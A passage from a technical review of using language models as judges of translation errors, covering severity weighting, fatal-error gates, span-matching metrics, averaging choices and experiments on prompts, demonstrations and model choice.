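A single mistake can affect several words. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with *eingeben*, the verb for entering data, instead of *eintreten*, to step in. The two verbs form the past tense with different auxiliaries, so the auxiliary was also wrong, and the annotator marked both words. A formula would count two errors, although a translator would see one wrong choice of verb.

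Guidelines can ask for one mark per cause. This makes the total fairer, but the judge must work out which errors share a cause, and a program that highlights the marks may miss some of the affected words.

#### Fatal errors

Some errors, such as a wrong dose in a medical leaflet, make a text useless however good the rest is. A critical severity level with a high weight partly reflects this. MQM-APE and LQM both use a weight of 25, while *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* uses 100 for errors that make a translation unusable and could harm someone's health, finances or reputation. But averaging over many texts can hide even a large penalty.

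A stricter option is a *gate*, which fails any text with a critical error, whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied a gate and score thresholds to machine translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. The pass and fail ratings showed that translations of a previously untranslated work were less reliable than their average scores suggested.

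A gate makes the result depend on single severity grades, so one false alarm can fail a good document. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a critical error in 2% of good segments. If these mistakes are independent, a flawless document of 50 segments has a 64% chance of failing (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

#### A separate overall score

ESA avoids all of these problems by letting the annotator weigh the errors together. The annotator can treat two marks as one mistake, ignore length, or give a very low score for one fatal error. The score can also reflect faults that have no clear location. For example, the ESA tutorial includes a translation that is unnatural throughout, with instructions to mark no errors and score it about 70.

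The drawback is that the error list no longer accounts for the score. Kocmi and colleagues tested their annotators' attention by replacing part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, but marked the random words in only 56%. When a score is computed from the list, a user can see exactly how many points each error took off. For this reason, the manga study keeps the score a model gives directly separate from the one computed from its error list.

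The choice also affects how researchers test judges. The human scores at WMT (2026) are ESA-style direct ratings. The organisers convert error reports into scores by default, so they compare a score computed from a list of errors with one that a person chose freely.

### Do models grade severity as people do?

All of these rules except ESA's depend on the severity grades, so it matters whether a model's grades resemble a person's. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested this with planted errors. They wrote a correct Chinese description of each of nine pictures of people, then made four wrong versions of each description by changing one character each time. For example, a man in a yellow shirt became a woman (gender), a boy (age), a man in a yellow coat (clothing type) or a man in a purple shirt (colour).

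Twenty-five students rated the wrong descriptions from 0 to 100, with one picture reserved for practice. They saw each description with either the picture or the correct description, never both. Four models then did the same task three times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao did it under both conditions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 can't process images, so they only compared texts.

The table shows the text comparison results relative to the rating for an age error. A lower rating means the rater treated the error as more severe.

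| Rater | Gender | Colour | Clothing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.3 lower | 12.5 lower | 8.4 higher |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 lower | 1.3 higher | 9.0 higher |
| Doubao | 22.1 lower | 4.2 lower | 3.3 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 lower | 1.0 higher | 8.3 higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3 lower | 4.4 higher | 10.8 higher |

People and models both rated gender errors as the worst, though the gap between these and other errors was smaller for every model. The clearest disagreement was over colour errors, which people rated much worse than age errors, while no model's ratings for the two differed by a statistically significant amount. Doubao ranked the error types in the same order as people did, but only its ratings for gender errors were clearly different from the rest.

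Showing GPT-4o the pictures did not bring its ratings closer to people's. The students rated colour and clothing errors about 6 points lower when they could see the picture, and hardly changed their other ratings. GPT-4o's ratings dropped by roughly 30 points for every type of error, so colour errors still did not stand out.

These differences are easy to miss in a summary statistic, because a judge's ratings can correlate well with human ratings even when the judge is too lenient on a whole class of errors. In the text comparison, the models' ratings had Pearson correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 with the human ones, which would normally count as good agreement.

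Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human perception of colour, though their experiment did not test this explanation. The human order also varies between experiments. In the earlier experiment on which they modelled theirs, people judged colour errors the most severe and age errors the least. The study is also limited as evidence about error reports, because the raters scored whole descriptions instead of grading listed errors, and in the text comparison they had a correct description to use as a reference.

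### Finding an error and grading it

The ORBIT study measured severity grades within error reports. Popov and colleagues had three experts annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations with RATE. They used two experts' annotations as the gold standard and compared the third expert's annotations with them in the same way as the models' output.

They first counted how many of the gold major errors (severity 4 or 5) each evaluator marked at any severity. They then repeated the count using only marks with a severity of at least 3, so an evaluator could grade a severity 4 error one level too low and still get credit. The last column shows how many errors per segment each evaluator graded 4 or 5.

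| Evaluator | Major errors found | Found and graded 3 or higher | Errors graded 4 or 5, per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 1.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 53.1% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 6.12 |

The expert and the models all do worse in the second count. The expert gave a grade of 1 or 2 to about 17% of the major errors they had found. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so about as often, Claude did so for 21% and GPT-4.1 for 27%. Popov and colleagues conclude that both experts and models underrate major errors, and that grading is partly a separate skill from detection. GPT-4.1, for example, found more of the major errors than the expert but fell slightly behind once grades counted.

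However, the comparison starts from errors that the gold annotators graded 4 or 5, so most disagreements about severity will look like underrating. As the last column shows, GPT-5.4 used the top two grades about 1.5 times as often as the expert, so it was not lenient overall, but it often disagreed about which errors were major. Claude used them less often. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the least in the second count, but only because it called so many errors major, and just 15% of those matched a gold major error.

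Human grades are also inconsistent over time. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped with one from the first round, and 17% both overlapped and had the same severity. Almaghout and colleagues found that both people and models agreed less about minor errors than about major ones.

A wrong grade can change a score as much as a missed error. If a judge finds all three errors in the forecast but calls "dry" minor, the MQM penalty falls from 11 to 7. If it grades "dry" correctly but misses "is", the penalty falls only to 10. Popov and colleagues therefore recommend extra calibration of severity wherever a score threshold or gate depends on it.

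### Anchors and worked cases

The most common way to stabilise grades is to anchor each one with a description. FACET uses the same four descriptions in all three of its prompts, ranging from a slight change of wording with no effect on clarity (1) to a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful (4). The judge outputs only the number, and a program later counts 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major. If that boundary is in the wrong place, the developers can move it without running the judge again.

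General descriptions of severity levels leave many cases open, so the RATE guidelines add rules for particular ones. Annotators should consider severity 2 for a wrong dash or quotation mark, and severity 4 if a translator ignores the established translation of a name. Demonstrations can likewise show a model how to grade particular cases. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), which introduced AutoMQM, chose demonstrations at random and checked that they had a balance of major and minor errors. For ORBIT, Popov and colleagues chose demonstrations that covered most error categories and severity levels, and had several experts agree on the annotations.

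There is little evidence on whether any of this improves the grades. The ORBIT tests mostly measured whether a judge found the right spans, but one measure does depend on grades, the share of errors graded 4 or 5 that match a gold major error. When a prompt with full definitions and severity anchors replaced a brief one, this share fell from 59% to 55% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 72% to 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74% to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The longer prompt also defined the error categories in more detail, so the anchors may not have caused these changes.

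Demonstrations had a clearer effect on detection than on grading. When Popov and colleagues added two of their selected demonstrations to GPT-5.2's most detailed prompt, the share of major errors the model found rose from 53% to 63%. The share of its high-severity grades that matched a gold major error rose only from 66% to 68%.

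## How do you measure whether the reported errors are the right ones?

A judge can give a text the right score for the wrong reasons. Suppose it marks "warmer" in the weather forecast as a major error and misses "dry". The false alarm offsets the missed error, so the MQM penalty is still 11. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) suggests that such cases make comparisons of scores noisy. Comparing the errors themselves avoids this but is harder than it looks.

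The judge's errors are hard to match to the human's because each decides how many spans to mark and where each span begins and ends. For example, a judge might report "dry" and "thunderstorms is likely" where the human marked "dry", "thunderstorms" and "is". The judge has found "dry", but its other span could count as finding "thunderstorms", "is", both or neither.

### Three ways to match spans

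Perrella and colleagues compare the two lists by pairing their spans. Each reported span gets at most one gold span as its partner, and each gold span gets at most one reported span. If several pairings are possible, a program chooses the one with the highest F1. The researchers studied three rules for making pairs and giving credit:

- *Exact match:* both spans must start and end at the same characters. Each pair earns a full point.
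- *Partial overlap:* the spans must share at least one character, or some higher minimum. Each pair still earns a full point.
- *Partial overlap with partial credit:* the spans must share at least one character, and the credit depends on how much they share.

Under the partial-credit rule, a reported span *r* and a gold span *g* that share *k* characters earn *k*/|*r*| credit toward precision and *k*/|*g*| toward recall, where |*r*| and |*g*| are the spans' lengths in characters. The program adds up each type of credit over all pairs, then divides the precision total by the number of reported spans and the recall total by the number of gold spans.

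In the forecast, "dry" is a perfect match under every rule. The span "thunderstorms is likely" has 23 characters, including spaces, and shares 13 of them with "thunderstorms".

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Partial overlap | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Partial credit | (1 + 13/23)/2 = 0.78 | (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 | 0.72 |

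The last F1, for example, is 2 × 0.78 × 0.67 / (0.78 + 0.67) = 0.72. The program could also pair the long span with "is", but they share only 2 characters, so F1 would fall to 0.60.

All three rules count "is" as missed, because the long span is already matched to another error. Other measures allow a span to match more than one error. At WMT in 2019 and 2020, the organisers compared each span with the span on the other side that overlapped it most. By that measure, the judge's recall would be 3/3, although it reported only two errors, and its F1 would be 0.88.

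Letting one span match several others can also produce two different counts of matches. *In the Blind* (2026) compared human annotation with the output of xCOMET, a model trained to mark translation errors. It found that 859 of the 1,874 human spans overlapped an xCOMET span, while 878 of the 4,433 xCOMET spans overlapped a human one. The counts differ because several xCOMET spans can fall inside one human span. Perrella and colleagues chose one-to-one pairing because the number of errors affects an MQM score, so a judge should get full marks only if it reports the right number. They don't consider this pairing better for every purpose.

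A stricter overlap threshold is another option. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts two spans as a match if they share at least 80% of the shorter span's characters. In one of its examples, a 60-character human span and a 40-character candidate share 34 characters. They match, since 34/40 is 85%, even though the candidate covers little more than half of the human span. This rule still favors long spans, because a judge that marks a whole sentence matches any error inside it.

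Researchers can also require the error categories to agree. Kasner and colleagues report a "hard" F1, which counts an overlap only if both annotators chose the same category, and a "soft" F1, which ignores categories. The gap between the two shows how much of the disagreement is about categories. In a system for finding errors in translations of Arabic dialects, *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) found that missed and unmatched spans were much more common than wrong categories on matched spans.

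### Counting characters instead of errors

In 2025, WMT compared errors character by character instead of pairing spans (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The scoring program counted how many errors the judge and the human had marked at each character. A character earned full credit if the severities agreed and half credit if they did not.

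Suppose the judge calls both of its spans in the forecast major. It has marked 3 + 23 = 26 characters, and the human 3 + 13 + 2 = 18. The judge's spans cover all 18, but the human called "is" minor, so those two characters together earn one point instead of two. Precision is 17/26 = 0.65, recall is 17/18 = 0.94, and F1 is 0.77. The judge loses very little for not reporting "is" as a separate error.

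Perrella and colleagues object that this method gives long errors more weight, although neither MQM nor ESA bases severity on length. A judge that found only "thunderstorms" would get an F1 of 0.84, while one that found both "dry" and "is" would get 0.43. If each error counted for one point instead, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.80. A judge could also get a perfect F1 by reporting each of the 18 characters as a separate error with the right severity, which would raise the uncapped MQM penalty from 11 to 82.

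The weighting matters most when annotators mark whole segments, as they often did for translations into Maasai. Compared with the first human annotator, a second one had an F1 of 93% for Maasai but only 12% for Japanese. Part of the reason is probably that two people who reject an entire segment agree on every character in it. (Perrella and colleagues warn that the same person may have annotated some translations twice, which would make agreement look too high.)

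Half credit applies only where the judge and the human both marked something, so the measure penalizes an invented major error no more than an invented minor one of the same length. Half credit also requires a common severity scale. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026), which applies the WMT measure to translated speech, had to match xCOMET's "critical", "major" and "minor" to the human labels. It reports F1 with and without the severity adjustment.

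WMT26 (2026) switched to partial credit with one-to-one pairing and added severity weights of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one. A false alarm or missed error therefore lowers the score less if it is minor, and a pair with different severities gets reduced credit. For the forecast, precision stays at 0.78, but recall rises to 2/2.25 = 0.89 because the missed error is minor, which raises F1 from 0.72 to 0.83.

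### Averaging over many texts

A test usually contains thousands of texts, and there are two common ways to combine the results. *Micro-averaging* pools the spans from all texts and calculates precision, recall and F1 once. *Macro-averaging* calculates F1 for each text and takes the mean, so a text with one error has as much influence as a text with twenty.

Macro-averaging needs a rule for texts without errors, where recall would require dividing by zero. Perrella and colleagues set F1 to 1 if neither the judge nor the human marks an error, and to 0 if only one of them marks any.

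Suppose a test has four forecasts. Forecast 1 contains the three familiar errors, and the others have none. A working judge finds exactly "dry" and "thunderstorms" in forecast 1, raises one false alarm in each of forecasts 2 and 3, and reports nothing in forecast 4. A silent judge never reports anything.

| Judge | F1 on forecasts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.80, 0, 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
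| Silent | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The judge that reports no errors scores best under macro-averaging because most of the texts have no errors. Error-free texts are also common in real data. In the MQM test sets from 2022 to 2024, the share of translations with no marked errors ranged from 18.9% for Chinese–English to 77.4% for English–Spanish.

### Tests with deliberately worse judges

Nobody knows the true ranking of judges, so it is hard to prove that one measure is better than another. Perrella and colleagues therefore made judges worse on purpose and checked whether their scores fell. They started with error reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B produced on the MQM test sets.

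The first test added more and more characters to both ends of every reported span, which makes a report less precise without finding any new errors. F1 fell under partial credit, as it should. Under exact match, it dropped to almost zero after a few extra characters, which suggests the rule is too strict for a task where people often disagree about boundaries. Under partial overlap, F1 rose because longer spans are more likely to touch a gold span. A developer could therefore improve a judge's score under this rule just by making it mark more text.

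The effect also appeared when Thakaa's developers widened their system's spans. Its score rose by 0.0090 under a measure based partly on shared characters, but by only 0.0019 under micro-averaged partial credit.

Perrella and colleagues then deleted reported errors at random. As they deleted more, micro-averaged F1 fell but macro-averaged F1 rose, because the deletions left more reports empty and many texts had no gold errors. Deleting the error from every report that contained only one raised the macro average further. They therefore recommend partial credit with micro-averaging.

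The choice of measure can change which evaluator looks best. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 evaluators on WMT 2025's MQM data, which covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The table gives the ranks of five.

| Evaluator | Exact match, micro | Partial overlap, micro | Partial credit, micro | WMT 2025 characters, micro | Partial credit, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
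| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| xCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Tagged Span Annotation, second entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AutoLQA-4.1, a GPT model trained on annotated translations, came first under macro-averaging with every matching rule, but under micro-averaged partial credit it had the lowest F1, with a recall of 6%. Tagged Span Annotation fell from first place under exact match to twelfth when matches were counted by character, probably because its prompt asks for the smallest faulty stretch of text.

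The official WMT 2025 results show a similar reversal across all 16 language pairs. GemSpanEval, a Google model trained to mark errors, had the best micro F1 among the main entries (13.5%, against 11.6% for Tagged Span Annotation). Under macro-averaging, Tagged Span Annotation led by 30.3% to 13.5%. Lavie and colleagues suggest that Tagged Span Annotation did poorly on segments with a lot of marked text. For example, many translations into Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong dialect, so annotators marked them in full. The deletion tests suggest another possible cause: Tagged Span Annotation reported few errors, so it would have benefited from the many texts that had none.

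Popov and colleagues kept partial overlap, rather than partial credit, as the main measure in their ORBIT study because they wanted to know whether a judge had identified the same error as an expert, even if the judge marked a phrase where the expert marked a word. Under partial credit, the precision of their three single-model judges fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, while a human expert's fell by only 6. The judges' F1 went from slightly above the expert's to below it.

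Popov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 match spans by whether they described the same error, ignoring their exact boundaries. With this matching, the judges and the expert had similar F1 scores, which suggests that the judges' spans were often too long but concerned the right errors. However, GPT-5.4 was one of the judges under test, so it may have favoured reports like its own.

Each position is reasonable for some uses. Exact boundaries matter little to an editor who will read the explanation, but they matter if a program will replace the marked words. Partial credit is safer for ranking judges, because developers cannot raise a judge's score just by making it mark longer spans.

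### The gamma coefficient

F1 gives no credit for a near miss. If a judge marks "will be" instead of "dry", it has found the right part of the sentence but gets no credit because the spans share no characters. F1 also doesn't correct for chance matches, which are more likely when both annotations mark a lot of text.

The *gamma* coefficient, which Kasner and colleagues use alongside F1, addresses both problems. A program looks for the best alignment between the two sets of spans and calculates its *disorder*, which grows with the distance between aligned spans and with differences in their categories. Spans without a partner add to the disorder too. The program then compares the result with the disorder it would expect by chance:

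γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

If the observed disorder is 0.3 and the disorder expected by chance is 0.6, gamma is 0.5. Gamma is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a chance-level match, and it has no lower limit when annotations match worse than chance.

Gamma is harder to interpret than F1, because a user cannot work out from a value of 0.5 what share of the reported errors is real. It is also undefined when either side marks no errors, so Kasner and colleagues had to leave those texts out of the calculation.

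### Texts without errors

A good judge reports no errors in a correct text, but most span measures don't capture this well. Under micro-averaging, a false alarm in a correct text lowers precision, but an empty report adds nothing to the score. Under macro-averaging, an empty report gets full marks for that text, but any false alarm reduces its F1 to 0. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) notes that wrongly marking one character is then penalized as much as wrongly marking a long passage.

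Kasner and colleagues use a separate score for texts where at least one side marked nothing:

S = 1 / (1 + number of errors marked by the other side)

An empty report on a correct text scores 1, a report with one false alarm scores 1/2, and a report with three scores 1/4. The same formula applies when the text has errors and the report is empty, so a judge that reports nothing in the weather forecast also scores 1/4.

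A simpler approach is to check only whether a text contains any errors. Almaghout and colleagues calculated an F1 score for identifying texts without errors. On WMT's 2023 data, human annotators reached only 0.10 when compared with each other. The researchers suspect the score was low because the segments were several paragraphs long and annotators disagreed about whether small flaws counted as errors.

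WMT26 has a separate task for deciding whether a translation contains errors. A translation counts as error-free if the annotator marked no spans and gave it a score of at least 85. The organisers measure success with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If 70% of translations contained errors, a program that always answered "contains errors" would be 70% accurate, but its Matthews coefficient would be 0.

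Researchers can also leave correct texts out of the test. Štulc and Drchal kept only the 867 examples in their translation data that had at least one marked error. This makes sense for comparing output formats, but a test without correct texts can't measure how often a judge reports errors in them.

### Real errors missing from the gold annotation

All of these measures treat the human annotation as complete, so a real error that the annotators missed counts as a false alarm when a judge reports it. Suppose a text has ten errors and the annotators found four. A judge that reports eight of the ten, including those four, has a measured precision of 0.5, even though all eight are real errors. A judge that reports only the annotators' four would get a perfect score.

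Even experts often find different errors. When Popov and colleagues compared one professional linguist with another using partial overlap, precision was 44% and recall 47%. More than half of the errors each expert marked therefore had no match in the other's list. Some were probably debatable points of style, but it is unlikely that most were wrong.

Judges look even less precise when annotators mark few errors. Perrella and colleagues found that the WMT 2025 entries averaged 21.6% precision on data with MQM annotation but 10.2% on data with ESA annotation, where annotators tend to mark fewer errors. Recall was slightly higher on the ESA data (20.6% compared with 17.0%). The languages also differed, so the number of errors marked may not be the only cause. People score low on such data too. Popov and colleagues found that a second human annotator had a precision of only 18% on a sample of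 WMT 2025's English–Chinese translations.

Annotators mark more errors when they can see a model's suggestions. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which ESA annotators marked 1.6 spans per segment with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. In an experiment by Popov and colleagues, experts first annotated 600 translations alone, then revised their work after reading a judge's reports. Their average rose from 5.6 to 7.0 errors per segment, below the judge's 8.1, so they did not accept every reported error. However, Popov and colleagues did not check whether the added errors were real, and the reports may have led the experts to mark text they would otherwise have considered acceptable.

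## Which design choices make the report better?

A judge's developer chooses its instructions, demonstrations, model and number of calls per text. Published judges often differ in all four, so comparing them rarely shows which choice explains a difference in their results. In the ORBIT study, Popov and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Their results cover only translation, but smaller experiments on other kinds of text test some of the same choices.

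### The ORBIT experiment

The test set contains 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 data, split roughly equally among fiction, news, speech and social media posts. Each passage has two Russian translations, for a total of 600. The researchers preferred passages whose translations differed subtly. The translations scored 9.3 out of 10 on average, so a judge mostly had to find small flaws.

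The researchers used two of the three professional linguists' RATE annotations of each translation as the gold standard. They compared each report with the two annotations separately and averaged the results. The third linguist's own report had an F1 of 45.5%, counting any overlap between two spans as a match. The researchers also measured how often a judge's MQM points ranked the better translation of each pair first. The third linguist's points did so for 75.3% of pairs.

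Popov and colleagues chose the instructions first, then the demonstrations, the model and the number of calls, because testing every combination would have taken too many runs. An option they rejected early might therefore have worked better with a later choice. This happened once, when adding demonstrations to the prompt changed which instructions worked best.

### Instructions

The researchers wrote three versions of a RATE prompt. The brief version has a short task description, the severity scale and the output format. The full version also defines the error categories and anchors the severities. The third version adds inline examples, each a few words showing what belongs in a category. In the weather prompt, an inline example might be "contradiction, such as 'dry' when the data give rain".

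They compared these with GEMBA-MQM and prompts they adapted from the human guidelines for MQM and ESA. The table gives F1 as a percentage. Only GEMBA-MQM and the prompts in the last two rows include demonstrations.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 27.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| MQM guidelines | 31.4 | 32.4 | 24.0 |
| ESA guidelines | 35.5 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
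| RATE, brief | 34.2 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| RATE, full | 31.2 | 36.0 | 30.9 |
| RATE, full with inline examples | 39.3 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| RATE, full with inline examples, plus two demonstrations | 44.8 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| RATE, brief, plus two demonstrations | 45.7 | 47.3 | 43.4 |

With GPT-5.2, the full definitions did worse than the brief prompt until the researchers added inline examples, which raised F1 by 8 points. The researchers suggest that definitions alone restrict the model too much. But the same examples raised F1 by only 1.5 points for Claude and had no effect for Gemini, so the large gain may be specific to GPT-5.2.

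The gold annotations followed RATE, so they might favour RATE prompts. But the brief RATE prompt also beat the MQM prompt on two sets of MQM annotations, by 2.7 points for English–German and 8.4 for Chinese–English.

A prompt that finds more of the right errors does not necessarily rank translations better. With GPT-5.2, the prompt with inline examples put the better translation first in 56.7% of pairs, compared with 60.7% for GEMBA-MQM. (The difference is only 12 pairs out of 300.)

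Kasner and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding that a brief prompt can be enough. They tested prompts on 84 computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. When they removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, F1 fell from 20% to 11% for Llama 3.3 and from 25% to 20% for DeepSeek-R1, and both models reported more errors.

The two results are compatible if a judge needs to know what counts as an error but gains little from further detail. The brief RATE prompt still described the task and the severity scale. Kasner and colleagues also gave credit only if the model chose the right error category, so their guidelines could help a model label errors as well as find them.

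Rules that keep the judge on its task seem to help too. Kartáč and colleagues tested their prompt on summaries and dialogues by comparing the scores of five judges with human scores. Removing the rules, such as the one against assessing other qualities, affected individual models differently, but on average it made the judges' combined scores worse, lowering their correlation with human scores by up to 0.056. Switching the severity and overall scales between words and numbers hardly changed the combined scores, but it strongly affected some individual models. A developer who uses only one model therefore has more reason to test such details.

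Telling the model to reason step by step can make the report worse. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 reported 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 fell from 20% to 9%. Kasner and colleagues found that the model often dropped a real error after finding an argument against it. The instruction made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers even without being told to.

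### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows a model a complete report, including how many errors a careful annotator would mark in a whole text, so the choice of annotator matters.

Popov and colleagues compared demonstrations from three sources, using GPT-5.2 and the prompt with inline examples. Without demonstrations, F1 was 39.3%. Demonstrations based on WMT's ESA annotations lowered it to an average of 37.0%, and those annotated by a single linguist left it roughly unchanged. Only demonstrations with annotations that several linguists had discussed and agreed on raised F1 consistently.

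The researchers blame noise in the WMT annotations. Another likely reason is that WMT's annotators mark few errors. On the 600 test translations, they found only 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked. A demonstration taken from WMT's annotations could teach a judge to leave out most errors.

The number of demonstrations mattered less than their quality. Going from one to eight barely changed the average F1, though results with a single demonstration were less stable. F1 rose to 44.8% with two selected demonstrations that together covered about 85% of RATE's categories and severities. Adding a third or fourth to complete the coverage did not improve it further.

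With these two demonstrations, the brief prompt did slightly better than the longer ones, so good demonstrations can largely replace definitions. They could not make up for the rest of the prompt, though, since GEMBA-MQM reached only 34.7% with the same two. The brief prompt with two demonstrations became ORBIT's standard single-call judge.

Claude and Gemini also gained about 10 points from the two demonstrations, the most consistent improvement in the study. But the gain depended heavily on the gold annotation. The next table compares the brief prompt with and without the same two English–Russian demonstrations on other data. All figures are percentages, and the first row is for GPT-5.2.

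| Gold annotation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATE, English–Russian | 26.5 → 42.4 | 48.3 → 49.6 | 34.2 → 45.7 |
| MQM, English–German | 35.4 → 41.5 | 43.2 → 37.1 | 38.9 → 39.2 |
| MQM, Chinese–English | 41.8 → 50.6 | 55.7 → 49.5 | 47.7 → 50.0 |
| ESA, Czech–German | 32.1 → 39.6 | 27.6 → 22.1 | 29.7 → 28.3 |
| ESA, English–Italian | 51.0 → 60.1 | 14.2 → 11.6 | 22.2 → 19.4 |
| ESA, English–Chinese | 49.9 → 61.5 | 12.9 → 10.7 | 20.4 → 18.3 |

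The demonstrations raised recall on every dataset, probably because they led the judge to report more errors. This helps when the gold annotation is as thorough as the demonstrations, but when annotators mark few errors, most of the extra reports count as false alarms.

The language of the demonstrations does not explain why the gains were small. Popov and colleagues also tried two demonstrations in the matching language pair for each MQM dataset, and these did no better than the Russian ones. This supports Kocmi and Federmann's decision to use the same examples for every language pair in GEMBA-MQM, although they had expected examples in the matching language to work better.

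The pattern may also explain why Almaghout and colleagues found that demonstrations did not bring their four models closer to human annotators. They tested on MQM and ESA data, where the ORBIT results would predict little or no gain. However, they report the finding in one sentence, without figures or a description of the demonstrations, so nobody can check this explanation.

Whether demonstrations help seems to depend on the model. In the data-to-text experiment by Kasner and colleagues, five demonstrations raised Llama 3.3's F1 from 20% to 25% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 25% to 21%. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed that demonstrations make R1 worse. The ORBIT study can't show whether better demonstrations would have helped R1, because it didn't test R1 without demonstrations.

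A developer can guard against the model reporting too many or too few errors by choosing demonstrations that contain different numbers of errors. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) used examples with many errors, a moderate number and none.

### Choosing the error types for each text

Another approach is to tailor the instructions to each text. A weather forecast full of numbers needs different checks from a short story, and listing every possible error type makes the model more likely to report false errors in both.

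Xu and colleagues built such a system for translation. It uses small trained classifiers, called *routers*, to choose which MQM error types the judge should see:

1. A router selects up to three of seven main categories, such as accuracy or style.
2. A second router stops the process if the translation looks error-free.
3. Otherwise, the judge checks the translation with a short list of subcategories.
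4. A third router looks at the translation and the judge's first report, and decides whether to repeat the check with a longer list.

The table shows results for Chinese–English translations with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The figures are percentages based on counts of individual words, so they are not comparable with ORBIT's.

| Error types in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
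| None | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Short fixed list | 14.8 | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Medium fixed list | 15.4 | 66.0 | 25.0 |
| Full fixed list | 10.9 | 76.5 | 19.1 |
| Chosen by the judge itself | 21.0 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| Chosen by the routers | 22.3 | 69.8 | 33.8 |

All three fixed lists gave a lower F1 than no list. One sentence in the test data shows why. The Chinese text mentions the cultural backgrounds of China and the West, but the translation has "the cultural context of the Midwest". It also wrongly attributes an opinion to the author. Without a list, the judge marked one of the translation's nine wrong words. With the medium list, it marked seven of them and one correct word. With the full list, it marked all nine, but also 20 of the 26 correct words.

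Much of the benefit came from deciding when to stop. Adding the second router to the full list raised F1 from 19.1% to 23.0%, and adding the decision about longer lists raised it to 30.0%. The second router let the system skip 23% of the translations, but it wrongly skipped 6.5% of the translations that contained errors, so the judge could not find those errors.

The routers need training data, which limits the method. They learned from human annotations of the same kind as the test data, so they may have learned what those annotators tended to mark. Without trained routers, the gain was small for Chinese–English and absent for English–German, where F1 was 20.9% when the judge chose its own error types and 21.1% with no list. It is also unclear whether larger models would benefit, since the largest judge Xu and colleagues combined with routers had 8 billion parameters.

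### The choice of model

Popov and colleagues ran the single-call judge on thirteen models with the same prompt and demonstrations. The table gives percentages, except for the number of errors per translation, which leaves out errors of severity 1.

| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Errors reported | Better translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 5.3 | 75.3 |
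| GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 5.6 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 5.1 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 4.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.9 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 4.0 | 68.0 |
| Grok-4 | 50.4 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 7.0 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 12.0 | 53.0 |

The three best models have almost the same F1 but suit different purposes. GPT-5.4 finds more errors, which helps an editor who can dismiss false alarms quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro raises fewer false alarms and was nearly as good as the linguist at ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported more than twice as many errors as the linguist but still found fewer of the real ones, and its choices between two translations were little better than chance.

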